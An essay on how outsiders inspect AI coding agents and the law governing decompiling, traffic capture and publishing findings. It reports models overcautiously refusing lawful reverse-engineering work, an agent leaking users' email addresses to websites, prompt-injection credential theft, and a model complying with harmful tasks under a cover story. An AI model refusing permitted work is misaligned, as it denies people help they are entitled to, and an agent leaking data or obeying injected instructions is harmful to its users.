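Spence and colleagues tested 44 protection techniques, more than half of which had no public version that a model could have learned from. The techniques reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models, lost only 0.10 points, though each point cost about 1.5 times as much.

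The security firm Quarkslab similarly argues in *Defeating AI Assisted Reverse Engineering or at Least Trying To* that a program containing everything needed to produce its own secrets is "broken by design", but that obfuscation makes recovering them more expensive.

Obfuscating a coding agent would mainly hide the conditions under which the client behaves differently. A proxy would still record the same requests, because obfuscation would not change what the client sends. Heavy obfuscation might have kept the date marks hidden for much longer than Anthropic's one-byte key did.

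Mandel and colleagues expect vendors to move as much code as they can to their own servers, where outsiders cannot access it. Vendors of coding agents can do this only in part, because a program on the user's machine has to open files and run commands. But they can keep prompts and rules on their servers, as OpenAI already does with Codex's prompts.

### Refusals and account bans

In the autumn of 2026, many people with no training in reverse engineering began doing it with Reverse Engineer Anything, an open-source project that connects coding agents to decompilers. The project had more than 200,000 GitHub stars by October, according to InfoQ. In *Reverse Engineer Anything*, Koebler (2026) describes people putting new operating systems on their televisions and reviving devices that manufacturers had abandoned.

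Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October, limiting its models' advanced cybersecurity abilities to organisations it approved. According to Tom's Hardware, users then reported that Claude refused to analyse a Windows crash file or remove unwanted software from a Samsung television. Most of the complaints came in the last week of October. Jarred Walton, who used to work for Tom's Hardware, told the publication that Claude had checked his own software without trouble until 31 October. The older model Opus 4.8 still did the work. A Reddit user reported losing an account for using Reverse Engineer Anything with Opus 5.5 and then getting it back.

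By 10 November, Koebler had found users in the project's chat group who said that Claude was "refusing to decompile anything". A user called log4j, who had used Codex to study Samsung televisions, said OpenAI had banned the account for "cyber abuse". Others described warnings and restrictions. These reports come mostly from the users themselves, and readers cannot see what else those users had asked the models to do.

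Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He said OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. This is one employee's statement, but the benchmark results fit it. GPT-6 Astra's public version gave no usable answer for 81 of the 262 files in SRE-Bench, mainly because it refused. By the researchers' counts, those 81 included all 70 of the benchmark's games and device software files. Yet the model analysed most of the malware samples, so the refusals do not seem to follow a deliberate policy against reverse engineering.

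When the complaints appeared, Anthropic did not publicly explain why reverse engineering tasks were being refused, although it did confirm the separate rule against recreating games. The refusals may come from its cybersecurity safeguards, another instruction in the prompt, or both. An older model still worked, but this fits either explanation because the game rule also applied only to Opus 5.5.

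Koebler argues that big AI companies are protecting other big companies whose products people were modifying. Tom's Hardware suggests that the AI companies fear lawsuits. Neither offers direct evidence. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* notes that nobody has shown that removing advertisements triggered the blocks, or established a link with the closure of Decomp.wtf, a site that helped people take apart games.

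### The case for safeguards and the move to open models

Vendors defend the limits first by noting that attackers need reverse engineering too. Spence and colleagues cite a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, 46.5% of which come from vendors that do not publish source code. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model reverse-engineered components of an up-to-date phone, using steps a criminal could also follow, and found that an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them.

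OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. During testing, the model found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defence. At the launch, it said it planned to give defenders wider access, including for malware analysis, through a programme called Daybreak.

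Mandel and colleagues describe refusals as inconsistent and unaffected by whether the user owns the device. They cite Eric Pardee, who wanted to remove Amazon's software from a tablet he owned, which they consider lawful under current US exemptions. Claude stopped helping partway through, so he switched to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, Kimi K3, evaluated whether the request was legal and then helped him finish.

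Refusals create a further difficulty for people who inspect coding agents, because the company that makes the client also decides what its model may examine. Nobody has shown that Anthropic deliberately blocks audits of Claude Code, and a general safeguard against decompiling could block them unintentionally. Still, outsiders now have good reason to use a rival's model, as Bustamante did.

Matt Brown, a security consultant, told IBTimes UK that overcautious safeguards were a reason to invest in hardware and other models. Brown used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a propane tank's gas monitor. Running open-weight models locally takes suitable hardware and some skill, so the people who most need help may be least able to switch to them.

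Open models also weaken the protection vendors are trying to provide. Mandel and colleagues cite a US government assessment that puts GLM-5.3 only four months behind the best American models on cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's tests, the model refused openly harmful tasks but complied 64% of the time when the request came with a plausible cover story. A version altered to remove its refusals complied every time. Safeguards on commercial models can still slow down attackers who lack the skill or equipment to run their own, and can help vendors notice suspicious use, but they do neither once the work moves to a model on someone's own computer.

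## What the law permits an inspector to do

A coding agent may refuse to decompile a program that its user is legally allowed to decompile, because refusals and account bans follow vendors' policies, not the law. No court is known to have ruled on the inspection of a coding agent, so lawyers reason from older disputes about game consoles, printers and design software. Legality also depends on whether the inspector reads a bundle, decompiles a native program, decrypts traffic or publishes excerpts, and on whether American or European law applies.

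### Reading a bundle

Copyright law restricts copying and adapting a program but not reading it, so opening an installed bundle in a text editor raises few copyright issues. Most inspectors also extract the bundle, reformat it and rename its functions, which produces new copies and altered versions.

The leading American case on such copies is *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (1992), decided by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. Its engineers bought a console and three game cartridges, converted the machine code into readable source code and compared the three programs to find out what the console required. They put the results in a manual that they said contained only functional descriptions. Accolade then wrote its own games from the manual. Each game had 500,000 to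 1,500,000 bytes, of which 20 to 25 came from Sega.

The court agreed with Sega that copies made along the way can infringe copyright even if the finished product does not. But it held that disassembly is fair use, a defence to infringement, if it is the only way to reach the parts of a program that copyright does not protect and the person has a legitimate reason for wanting them. Copyright protects the way a programmer expressed something in code, not what the program does, so an inspector checking whether a client uploads files is looking for the unprotected part.

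An inspector who sells nothing also seems to be in a stronger legal position than Accolade, which was competing with Sega. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Sega Enters. Ltd. v. Accolade, Inc.*, the court found Accolade's purpose legitimate even though the company sold its games commercially.

A vendor could argue that the inspector didn't need to make a tidier copy because the bundle is already readable. That argument is weak when the file has thousands of functions and no meaningful names, but no court has considered it.

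Another American rule applies even when nobody infringes copyright. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids people to circumvent "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, including by descrambling or decrypting the work. A measure qualifies only if, in normal operation, it requires some information, process or treatment, applied with the owner's authority, to gain access.

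Minification almost certainly fails that test because nobody needs a key to open the file. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), another appeals court found that a printer's authentication check did not control access to the printer's program, since any buyer could read the code straight from the printer's memory. The Ninth Circuit similarly found in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that World of Warcraft's monitoring software did not control access to the game's code, which was already on the player's hard drive.

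Two of the inspections described earlier came closer to circumvention. Reading the domain lists in Claude Code meant reversing Anthropic's encoding, but the key was in the same file, and a list of domain names may not be a copyrighted work. Zechner disabled the anti-debugging check, though that check had never prevented anyone from reading the file.

In the European Union, the main law is Directive 2009/24/EC on computer programs. Under Article 5(3), anyone with a right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it works to determine the ideas behind it, as long as they do this while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program as they are entitled to. Article 8 voids contract terms that forbid this. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a copyright owner could not use a licence to stop a licensee from studying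 a program in this way.

Displaying a bundle on the screen fits Article 5(3) well. Reformatting and renaming fit less well, because Article 4 gives a program's owner the exclusive right to translate and alter it. The Court of Justice has not decided whether reformatting and renaming minified JavaScript counts as decompilation, which has stricter rules.

### Decompiling a native program

American law treats decompiling a native program much like reformatting a bundle. *Sega* applies directly, since Accolade had decompiled native programs. The Ninth Circuit went further in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). To write a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer, Connectix's engineers repeatedly copied the software built into the PlayStation, disassembled parts of it and watched it run in a simulated console. Sony argued that they could have made fewer copies, but the court required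 only that the method be necessary, not each use of it.

This would help an inspector of a program like the Grok Build client, because finding out when the client would send something else requires reading the code. A vendor could argue that nobody needs a decompiler to establish the uploads themselves, since cereblab proved them without citing any decompiled code.

The inspector needs a lawful copy. In *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992), the Federal Circuit appeals court accepted that reverse engineering could be fair use but ruled against Atari, partly because Atari's lawyers had obtained Nintendo's source code from the Copyright Office by falsely claiming to need it for a lawsuit. People who installed Claude Code in the normal way have an authorised copy of the bundle, but people who worked from the source published by mistake in March 2026 are in a weaker position.

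European law is stricter here. Article 6 of the directive allows decompilation only to obtain information necessary to make an independently created program work with other programs. The information must not already be readily available, and the person may decompile only the parts they need.

The Court of Justice added another ground in *Top System v. Belgium* (2021). Selor, the Belgian federal government's recruitment office, used software written by Top System. Selor decompiled part of it to disable a faulty function, and Top System sued. The court ruled, under an identically worded earlier directive, that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, but only as far as necessary, and need not meet the conditions of Article 6. A contract may regulate how the purchaser corrects errors but may not prohibit correction altogether.

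The court defined an error as a defect that makes the program malfunction. Grok Build's upload code did what xAI designed it to do, so a user who decompiled the client to find and disable that code would have trouble calling it an error. The user could argue that software for editing code malfunctions when it copies the whole project elsewhere, but no court has accepted such an argument.

EU law is more lenient about technical locks on programs. Article 7 of the directive covers people who distribute tools whose sole purpose is to defeat a program's protection, or who possess them for commercial purposes. It does not ban circumvention itself, as American law does. This difference would matter if vendors adopted the heavy obfuscation that Intezer recommends. Under section 1201, a vendor could claim that virtualised code is a scrambled work. An inspector could reply that the program runs for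 every user without a key and that obfuscation only slows reading.

### Recording one's own traffic

Recording what a client sends is legally safer for a user, and it also produces the strongest evidence. In the EU, Article 5(3) covers users observing a program while running it, and no contract can forbid this. Recording is safe only for traffic between the user's own machine and the vendor. Capturing colleagues' sessions on a shared network raises separate questions of privacy and interception.

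In the US, federal wiretap law allows a party to a communication to record it, unless the purpose is a crime or a civil wrong. Section 1201 mentions decryption, but it protects copyright owners, and much of the traffic is the user's own code and instructions. The system prompt and tool definitions are the vendor's text, but the proxy does not break anyone's encryption to read them, because the machine's owner chose to trust it. Zechner's recordings needed no decryption. No court has decided whether defeating certificate pinning would be circumvention.

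Ferstar could not open the archive that the ZCode client had prepared, but it apparently contained the developer's own project. If Ferstar or an employer owned the code and someone decrypted the archive for them, Z.ai could hardly complain that the copyright owner had not authorised it.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes access to a computer without authorisation. Inspectors can authorise access to their own laptops, but they take a bigger risk when they send their own requests to a vendor's server, as CplusHua's script does to fetch feature flags. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not using this law to prosecute good-faith security research, meaning testing for security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue and a state can still bring charges under its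 own law.

### Terms that forbid reverse engineering

Vendors can also restrict inspectors by contract. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms forbade users to decompile, disassemble or reverse engineer its services. OpenAI's terms forbade attempts to discover the source code or underlying components of its services, and xAI had a similar ban. These clauses did not apply where the law prohibits such restrictions. For a user in the EU, that exception covers at least the acts that Article 8 protects.

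The ban also has little effect on a client whose licence allows anyone to read and change its code. Codex and Grok Build now both have such a licence, though xAI had not yet published Grok Build's code when cereblab tested the client.

American courts have enforced such clauses. Harold Bowers sold add-on templates for design software under a licence that forbade reverse engineering, and a competitor, Baystate, reverse engineered them anyway. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that a customer can give up by contract the freedom to reverse engineer that copyright law allows. Judge Timothy Dyk dissented in part, warning that companies could use standard licences to abolish fair use.

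*Davidson v. Jung* (2005) is closer to traffic capture. Volunteers logged the traffic between Blizzard's games and Battle.net, the server on which people played them, to learn how the two communicated, and wrote a free substitute for the server. They had clicked to accept terms that forbade reverse engineering, and the appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that they had broken the contract. It also held that section 1201's exception for interoperability did not protect them, because the substitute server let people play unauthorised copies.

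The law varies across the country. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit refused to enforce a licence's ban on decompiling because the Louisiana statute behind the ban conflicted with federal copyright law. It is also unclear how well the other rulings apply to someone who only writes a report. Baystate and the Battle.net volunteers had produced substitutes for the plaintiffs' products, so the harm was easy to see. If customers left a vendor after reading an accurate report on its software, the vendor would have to show that the breach of contract, rather than the behaviour the report described, caused the loss. In practice, vendors can close the inspector's account at almost no cost.

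### Publishing excerpts

Publishing an inspection is legally riskier than studying the code privately. Accolade kept its printouts of Sega's code to itself, but most inspections in this field became useful only when somebody published them.

American fair use covers quotation for criticism, comment, news reporting and research. A judge weighs the purpose, the kind of work copied, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. Thereallo's cleaned-up version of a few functions does well on these factors because it is a tiny part of a large program and readers need it to check the claim. Zechner's site copies more because it displays whole system prompts, though Anthropic does not sell the prompts separately. Someone who posts an entire deobfuscated client has a poor case, since readers can check a claim about one function without the rest.

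Article 6 of the EU software directive forbids passing on information obtained by decompilation unless it is needed for interoperability. An inspector in Germany who lawfully decompiles a client could therefore break this rule by blogging about the findings. The directive puts no such limit on sharing what a person learns by observing the program under Article 5(3). EU law has a general exception for quotations, but whether it extends to program code is unsettled.

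Trade secret law is more favourable to inspectors. The U.S. Code (2021) excludes reverse engineering from its definition of "improper means" of learning a secret. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual* quotes a statement from the Senate's 1996 debate that replicating a secret after lawful access "should be fine" if it breaks no other law. The manual adds that defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that they could have found the secret through reverse engineering if they did not actually do so.

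This matters for the source released by mistake. The same statute covers people who disclose or use a secret when they had reason to know that it was one and that it had come to them "by accident or mistake". Reverse engineering the public bundle could not have revealed undercover mode or the programmers' comments. But a secret ends when enough people know it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to stop people from publishing a program for decrypting DVDs because it had already spread widely online. Anthropic's public action over the leak has relied on copyright, so no court has had to decide whether the source remained secret.

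The EU's trade secrets directive of 2016 likewise permits people to take apart a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a legally valid duty not to. It also protects people who disclose a secret in the public interest to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity. This protection fits what cereblab did more closely than the other European rules do, although a court would first have to find that xAI's uploads were misconduct.

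### Whether an exception covers undisclosed behaviour

Section 1201 has several permanent exceptions, and the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years. According to the Copyright Office's presentation, *Section 1201 of Title 17*, the permanent exceptions apply only in the circumstances the statute defines. No permanent exception is about checking whether a program does what its maker disclosed. The table compares the closest American and European provisions with that purpose.

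| Provision | What it allows | Obstacle for someone looking for undisclosed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| section 1201(f) | bypassing a lock to make an independent program work with another | the inspector is not writing a program |
| section 1201(i) | finding and disabling hidden collection of personal information | the inspector may have no other purpose |
| section 1201(j) | testing a computer's security with its owner's permission | the behaviour must be a security flaw |
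| temporary exemption for security research | good-faith testing of software on a lawfully acquired device | the behaviour must be a security flaw |
| Directive 2009/24/EC, Article 5(3) | observing a program while using it | does not cover decompilation |
| Directive 2009/24/EC, Article 6 | decompiling for interoperability | excludes decompiling for any other purpose |
| *Top System* | decompiling to correct errors | the behaviour is usually intentional |

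Section 1201(i) is the closest match in subject. It applies when a program collects "personally identifying information" about a person's online activities without conspicuous notice and without giving that person a way to prevent it. The date marks in Claude Code might qualify because they recorded something about the server a user connected to, Anthropic could link them to an account, and the published functions did not check for a setting that turned them off. But a court might find that a time zone and a match with a list do not identify anyone. Grok Build fits less well. A project's commit history names its authors, but it is hardly a record of online activities, and xAI could point to the configuration setting that blocked the upload.

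The main difficulty is the limit on what the inspector may do with the finding. The privacy exception allows circumvention solely to prevent the collection of information, and the only effect must be to identify and disable the program's ability to collect it. Someone who bypasses a lock to write an article has another purpose. Unlike the exceptions for interoperability and security testing, the privacy exception does not permit making or sharing tools.

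The temporary exemption for security research (Federal Register, 2024) applies only if researchers use what they learn mainly to promote the safety of the devices or the people who use them. Publication can meet that condition. The exemption covers "testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". A client that uploads passwords without telling the user is easy to describe as a security flaw. An altered apostrophe is harder to describe that way, although China's vulnerability database listed it as a risk. The discovery by ramoz that the client was testing shorter plans had nothing to do with security.

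The exemption seems to cover inspectors who do not know beforehand whether a vulnerability exists. Someone investigating whether a client leaks files is testing for a vulnerability even if the client turns out to be harmless, and the exemption refers to good faith. No court has confirmed this reading for this kind of software. The exemption is also no defence to claims under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

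These limits matter less than they seem to, because an inspector needs an exception to section 1201 only to circumvent a technical protection, and most clients have no meaningful protection. The exceptions would become important if vendors began encrypting their programs.

### The refused exemption for AI research

In 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a request for an exemption covering "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. The petitioners wanted to study harmful outputs of generative models, such as biased or sexually explicit content, and said section 1201 deterred them from bypassing safeguards such as account logins. Opponents called the proposal too broad and premature, and said the petitioners had not explained which protections researchers would need to bypass.

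The telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, which advises the Copyright Office on these requests, supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 would not apply to most of the proposed research but might apply to some prompts, and it believed academics who said the law had a chilling effect. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption. According to the Federal Register, she found that the researchers' problems came from other companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have helped.

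This refusal does not make research on coding agents unlawful. Perlmutter had narrowed the request to generative AI that users reach as an online service, but a coding agent's client is a program on the user's own machine, and the security research exemption can cover such a program. Her reasoning does apply to people whose accounts vendors have closed, because no change to section 1201 would require a vendor to keep a researcher as a customer.

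The next round of exemptions is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office announced on 28 October that it intends to recommend renewing all but one of the current exemptions until October 2030. The disputed one concerns the repair of medical devices, so the security research exemption, which is on the Office's list, *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, should be renewed. The Office has sorted new and disputed requests into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. It is unclear from the Office's overview whether any class covers research on AI.

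### Anthropic's takedown notices

Anthropic has used copyright law against people who published its code, but not against people who only studied it. Under section 512 of the DMCA, a copyright owner can send a website a notice that a user has posted infringing material. The site avoids liability by removing the material promptly, and no judge reviews the claim first. The user can send a counter-notice, after which the site normally restores the material in 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

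The early notice came in April 2025, after a developer deobfuscated Claude Code's client and posted the result on GitHub. Anthropic had the code removed, as TechCrunch's *Anthropic sent a takedown notice to a dev trying to reverse-engineer its coding tool* reported. Developers objected and compared Anthropic unfavourably with OpenAI, which had published its own client under a permissive licence. The notice was probably legally sound, because *Sega* protects copies made to understand a program, and posting the whole program publicly goes well beyond that.

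The notice that followed the accidental release reached GitHub late on Tuesday 31 March 2026, according to Ars Technica. It named one repository containing the source and nearly 100 of its forks, which are copies that other GitHub users made. But GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories, because the notice alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original.

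Many of the affected repositories were legitimate forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which evidently belonged to the same network. The developer Theo lost a fork that contained no leaked code. He had only edited a skill, a file of instructions for the agent, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Gergely Orosz, the newsletter writer who criticised xAI over Grok Build, said it was "neither OK, nor legal" to file a notice against something that does not infringe copyright.

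Orosz's first point is fair, but the legal one is doubtful. Section 512 makes the sender of a takedown notice liable for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes. The Ninth Circuit held in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015) that senders must also consider fair use before they file. Anthropic's notice overstated how many forks contained its code, but a hasty overstatement is not a knowing misrepresentation, and GitHub chose how widely to apply the notice.

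*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, a legal analysis, reports that within hours Anthropic narrowed its request to the one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest. Its title mistakes the number of repositories for the number of notices. The analysis adds that GitHub received 2,661 takedown notices in 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories. That is about 18 repositories per notice, so a single notice affecting 8,100 was highly unusual. Slashdot's headline, *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), wrongly implies that all of the affected repositories held the leaked source.

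### Rewrites made with AI

Slashdot reports that a programmer used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages, to keep the information available without risking a takedown. The new version soon became popular.

Programmers have long used clean-room rewrites to avoid copyright claims. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from the specification. Accolade's manual served a similar purpose. The separation matters because copyright covers translations and other adaptations as well as exact copies, so converting a program line by line from TypeScript to Python does not remove the original author's rights.

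People have described the AI-made versions as clean-room rewrites, but one person working with a model can easily skip the separation between reading the original code and writing the new version. The result may be closer to a translation if the model had access to the leaked files as it wrote, while the clean-room claim is much stronger if it worked only from a description of the program's behaviour. The leaked code might also have been in the model's training data, which the programmer could not easily check.

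One of these projects, Claw Code, says that independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code in it. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* calls this legally untested without a direct comparison between the two programs. Even a comparison that found no matching lines might not settle the question, because American courts can also compare the structure and organisation of programs after excluding the parts that copyright doesn't protect.

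A recent ruling may slightly help people who use AI to rewrite Claude Code. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers complained that GitHub's Copilot reproduced their code without their names and licence terms. A district court dismissed that claim, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing*, the court thought Copilot was best understood as learning from existing works and creating new ones, not as copying them. But the claim concerned the removal of copyright notices, not whether the output infringed copyright. The court was also considering a model that draws on patterns learned in training, whereas somebody rewriting Claude Code may give the model the program itself.

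American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). This complicates Anthropic's claim to Claude Code, because by the company's own account Claude wrote a large share of it. The parts that people wrote, selected or substantially edited still qualify, which is probably enough to support a takedown notice against a complete copy. A claim against a rewrite would be harder, because it would depend on deciding which parts of the original are protected. Nobody has yet litigated the question over a coding agent.

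### What the vendor owes its users

Vendors have legal duties too, whatever their terms forbid. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collects personal data needs a legal basis and must tell people what it collects and why. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive covers any information stored on a user's device, personal or not. A company may read that information only with informed consent, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. An agent has to read a source file to fix it, but Grok Build did not need the whole commit history to reply "OK". Claude Code used the time zone to catch resellers, and it is hard to see why it needed to do that to serve the user. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, including misleading omissions. In 2009 it brought a case against Sears over software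 that tracked nearly everything its users did online and disclosed this fully only deep in a long licence agreement. Sears settled and agreed to destroy the data. On that reasoning, a sentence in a privacy policy may not be enough to disclose something users would not expect, but neither the FTC nor any European regulator is known to have applied these rules to a coding agent's undisclosed behaviour.

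## How the cases compare and how vendors answered

Five of the six cases are entirely or mainly about Claude Code, and the other is about Grok Build. The first table compares what outsiders found, using the six levels of evidence: the code is present (1), it can be reached (2), it ran (3), data left the machine (4), the server accepted the data (5), and the vendor used it (6).

| Case | Method | Evidence | Undisclosed behaviour | Ran for ordinary users |
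|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's date marks | static analysis | 2, with 4 almost certain | marks classifying the user's endpoint and time zone | yes, with a custom endpoint |
| Grok Build's uploads | traffic capture and canaries | 5 | copying whole projects and their history | yes, by default |
| Plan mode experiment | static analysis | 2 from the code, 6 by the employee's account | shorter planning instructions and a record of users' reactions | yes, with a few thousand on the strictest version |
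| Release of Claude Code's source | reading the original source | 2 at most; not even 1 for code that the build removes | fake tools, undercover mode, unreleased features | only in part |
| Changes to the model's instructions | recorded requests, users' complaints | 5 for Zechner's recordings | edits to the system prompt, the rule on games | yes |
| Audits by AI models | static analysis, some traffic capture | 2, and 4 for startup requests | security weaknesses, details of telemetry | yes |

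The second table shows what the vendors did next.

| Case | First answer | Remedy | Outside check of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date marks | an engineer's posts on X, within about a day | removal in the next release | no published comparison known |
| Grok Build's uploads | a switch on the server and posts on X, about a day later | uploads off, deletion promised, source published | yes for the uploads, no for the deletion |
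| Plan mode experiment | a comment by the employee who ran it, in the discussion of the post | experiment ended | none known |
| Release of the source | a company statement the same day | package withdrawn, takedown notices, changes to the release process | withdrawal visible to anyone, the new process not |
| Changes to instructions | none known for the 2025 edits; a staff member's post on X about the game rule | game rule revised | none known |
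| Audits by AI models | none known | none known | nothing to check |

Outsiders got furthest on their own with Grok Build, because the client accepted their proxy's certificate and they could record the server's replies. The plan mode experiment reached level 6 only because the employee described the results. xAI's admission that it had retained data belongs between levels 5 and 6, since a company can store files without anyone opening them.

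### Which kinds of undisclosed logic affected users

The code in these cases identified users, collected their data, experimented on the product, instructed the model, hindered copying by competitors, or supported unreleased features. Some of it did more than one of these. For example, the date marks identified users in order to hinder copying, and Anthropic called them an experiment. I sort the code by what it did to people, because outsiders can see that in the program but usually have to rely on the vendor to explain its purpose.

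Of these cases, data collection affected users most. Grok Build's users lost control of their source code, and possibly of working passwords, regardless of what xAI did with the files afterwards.

A small amount of data can also cause trouble. In November 2026 a Claude Code user, taylor-edwards, complained on its official GitHub page that the assistant had included their email address in requests to websites while doing research. Lazzaroni (2026) reports in *Anthropic reconnaît avoir fait fuiter les adresses e-mail de ses utilisateurs* that several developers found traces of this in their own histories and that Anthropic apologised. The user blames the leak for dozens of fraudulent emails a day, which is hard to prove because spammers get addresses from many sources.

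The code that Thereallo published in June shows the client adding the user's email to the context, which suggests how the model knew the address. An agent could also find an address in Git's settings. Adding the email probably looked harmless when only Anthropic received it, since Anthropic already had its customers' addresses. It became a risk because the same model also writes requests to other people's websites.

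Identifying users affected fewer people, and how much it harmed them depends on what Anthropic did with the marks. If it closed accounts, some people lost a tool they relied on, perhaps because their company used a gateway. If it only counted resellers, it mostly damaged trust. LegitMichel777, quoted in The Decoder, called the practice "a fundamental violation of user trust".

Experiments and instructions can change the quality of the agent's work. Their effects range from trivial to serious, so an instruction's category is a poor guide to its importance. For example, dropping the instruction to explain shell commands matters more than adding a rule against emojis. Undercover mode also instructed the model, but the people with reason to object were the maintainers of other projects, not users.

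Code that hindered copying mostly had little effect on users. Nobody has shown that the fake tools caused ordinary users any errors. Hiding the domain lists, however, also made it harder for customers to find out what their client was doing.

Unreleased features affected users least, since most of them were not in the installed program.

### Employees' posts, statements, switches, source code and silence

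Anthropic left the explanation to one employee in three cases: plan mode, the date marks and the game rule. These posts were quick and fairly candid. The employee who ran the plan mode test gave the hypothesis, roughly how many people had the strictest version, and the early result. That is more than either company gave in its formal statements about its own case. But a post or comment reaches only the people who happen to see it, and an employee may not be able to commit the company to anything. Users in the plan mode discussion asked how to opt out and wanted such tests to be opt-in.

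Anthropic issued formal statements quickly when it needed to reassure customers. Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* reports that a spokesperson commented on the release of the source the same day, in a statement that began "Earlier today". The statement answered the question that worried customers most, whether their data had leaked. However, Malwarebytes was still waiting a week later for a detailed account of the date marks.

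A server-side switch protects users fastest, but it can also be the least visible remedy. With Grok Build, outsiders including cereblab and Peter Dedene confirmed that the switch worked. Gergely reports that the Amazon engineer Wes Eklund, who was tracking the uploads, also saw them stop. wetlink ran a probe and found them paused as well.

wetlink went further and published a script that users can run after every update to check that their local settings still block the uploads. According to wetlink's comment under cereblab's study, the script reports a failure if it cannot observe the block, or if only xAI's server is holding the uploads back. That is a sensible design. A test that merely looked for uploads would have passed on any machine after 13 July, including one with no protection of its own.

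Opening the source lets people examine the current client without reverse engineering it. On the day xAI published the code, Willison had Claude Code clone the repository and help him search it, and he found the disabled upload function. He presumed xAI had published the code to regain its users' trust.

Anthropic is not known to have replied to the AI audits, but its silence is hard to interpret. The worst weaknesses in bem's audit were of medium severity, and Anthropic may have fixed some of them without saying so. Anthropic also removed the date marks without announcing it. China's vulnerability database lists 2.1.196 as the last affected version, which suggests that somebody checked the next one, but the reports do not describe a test.

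Anthropic responded to the email complaints with an initial protection. Lazzaroni reports that tests published on 9 November raised doubts about whether it works.

### Why finders did not tell the vendor first

Security researchers usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the vendor prepares a fix, and the finder publishes once users have the fix or an agreed period, often 90 days, has passed. Waiting keeps the flaw from attackers while users are still exposed.

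Private reporting works well for ordinary flaws in coding agents. daily.dev summarises a flaw in Claude Code that let attackers steal secrets through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent reads. A researcher reported it privately, and Anthropic quickly stopped the commands involved from running without the user's approval.

Waiting to publish makes less sense when the vendor intended the behaviour, because the vendor already knows about it and there is usually no outside attacker to hide it from. The behaviour can also continue during the delay. If cereblab had given xAI 90 days, the client might have gone on copying projects until October.

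Private notice also gives the vendor a chance to remove the evidence. xAI could have turned off the uploads before cereblab published. Anyone who then tried to reproduce the study would have run the same program, with the same hash, and seen no uploads. They would have had to rely on cereblab's saved files and any old logs other users had kept.

The vendor may also reject the report. Willison's post about credential theft through Google's coding agent Antigravity describes a report that Google marked as "intended behavior". The post also notes that Google's page for security researchers lists both data theft and code execution through prompt injection. When a vendor says it does not consider something a flaw, the finder has no fix to wait for.

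The outsiders in these cases published their findings immediately and gave readers the means to check them. cereblab used fake passwords on a private machine, so the study exposed nobody else's data, and listed the hash of each saved file and the commands for repeating the test. Thereallo also gave the program's hash and signature. Agentpedia reports that another developer described the date marks in a public GitHub issue, where Anthropic's staff and other users could see it. The email complaint was also a public GitHub issue. Users of Grok Build could not file public issues with xAI because its issue tracker is closed.

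Publicity also seems to have sped up Anthropic's response. The first reports of Claude Code passing on email addresses date from April 2026, but Anthropic apologized only in November, within five days of taylor-edwards's post. The earlier reports may have been vague or never reached the right team, but seven months is a long time to take to respond to a problem the company agreed was real.

Telling the vendor first would still have had some advantages. cereblab had to withdraw a conclusion about large uploads, and wetlink had to withdraw a claim about privacy settings. xAI might have corrected both. It might also have mentioned the configuration line that blocked the uploads, which cereblab had not found. ramoz could have learned the reason for the shorter plans before accusing Anthropic.

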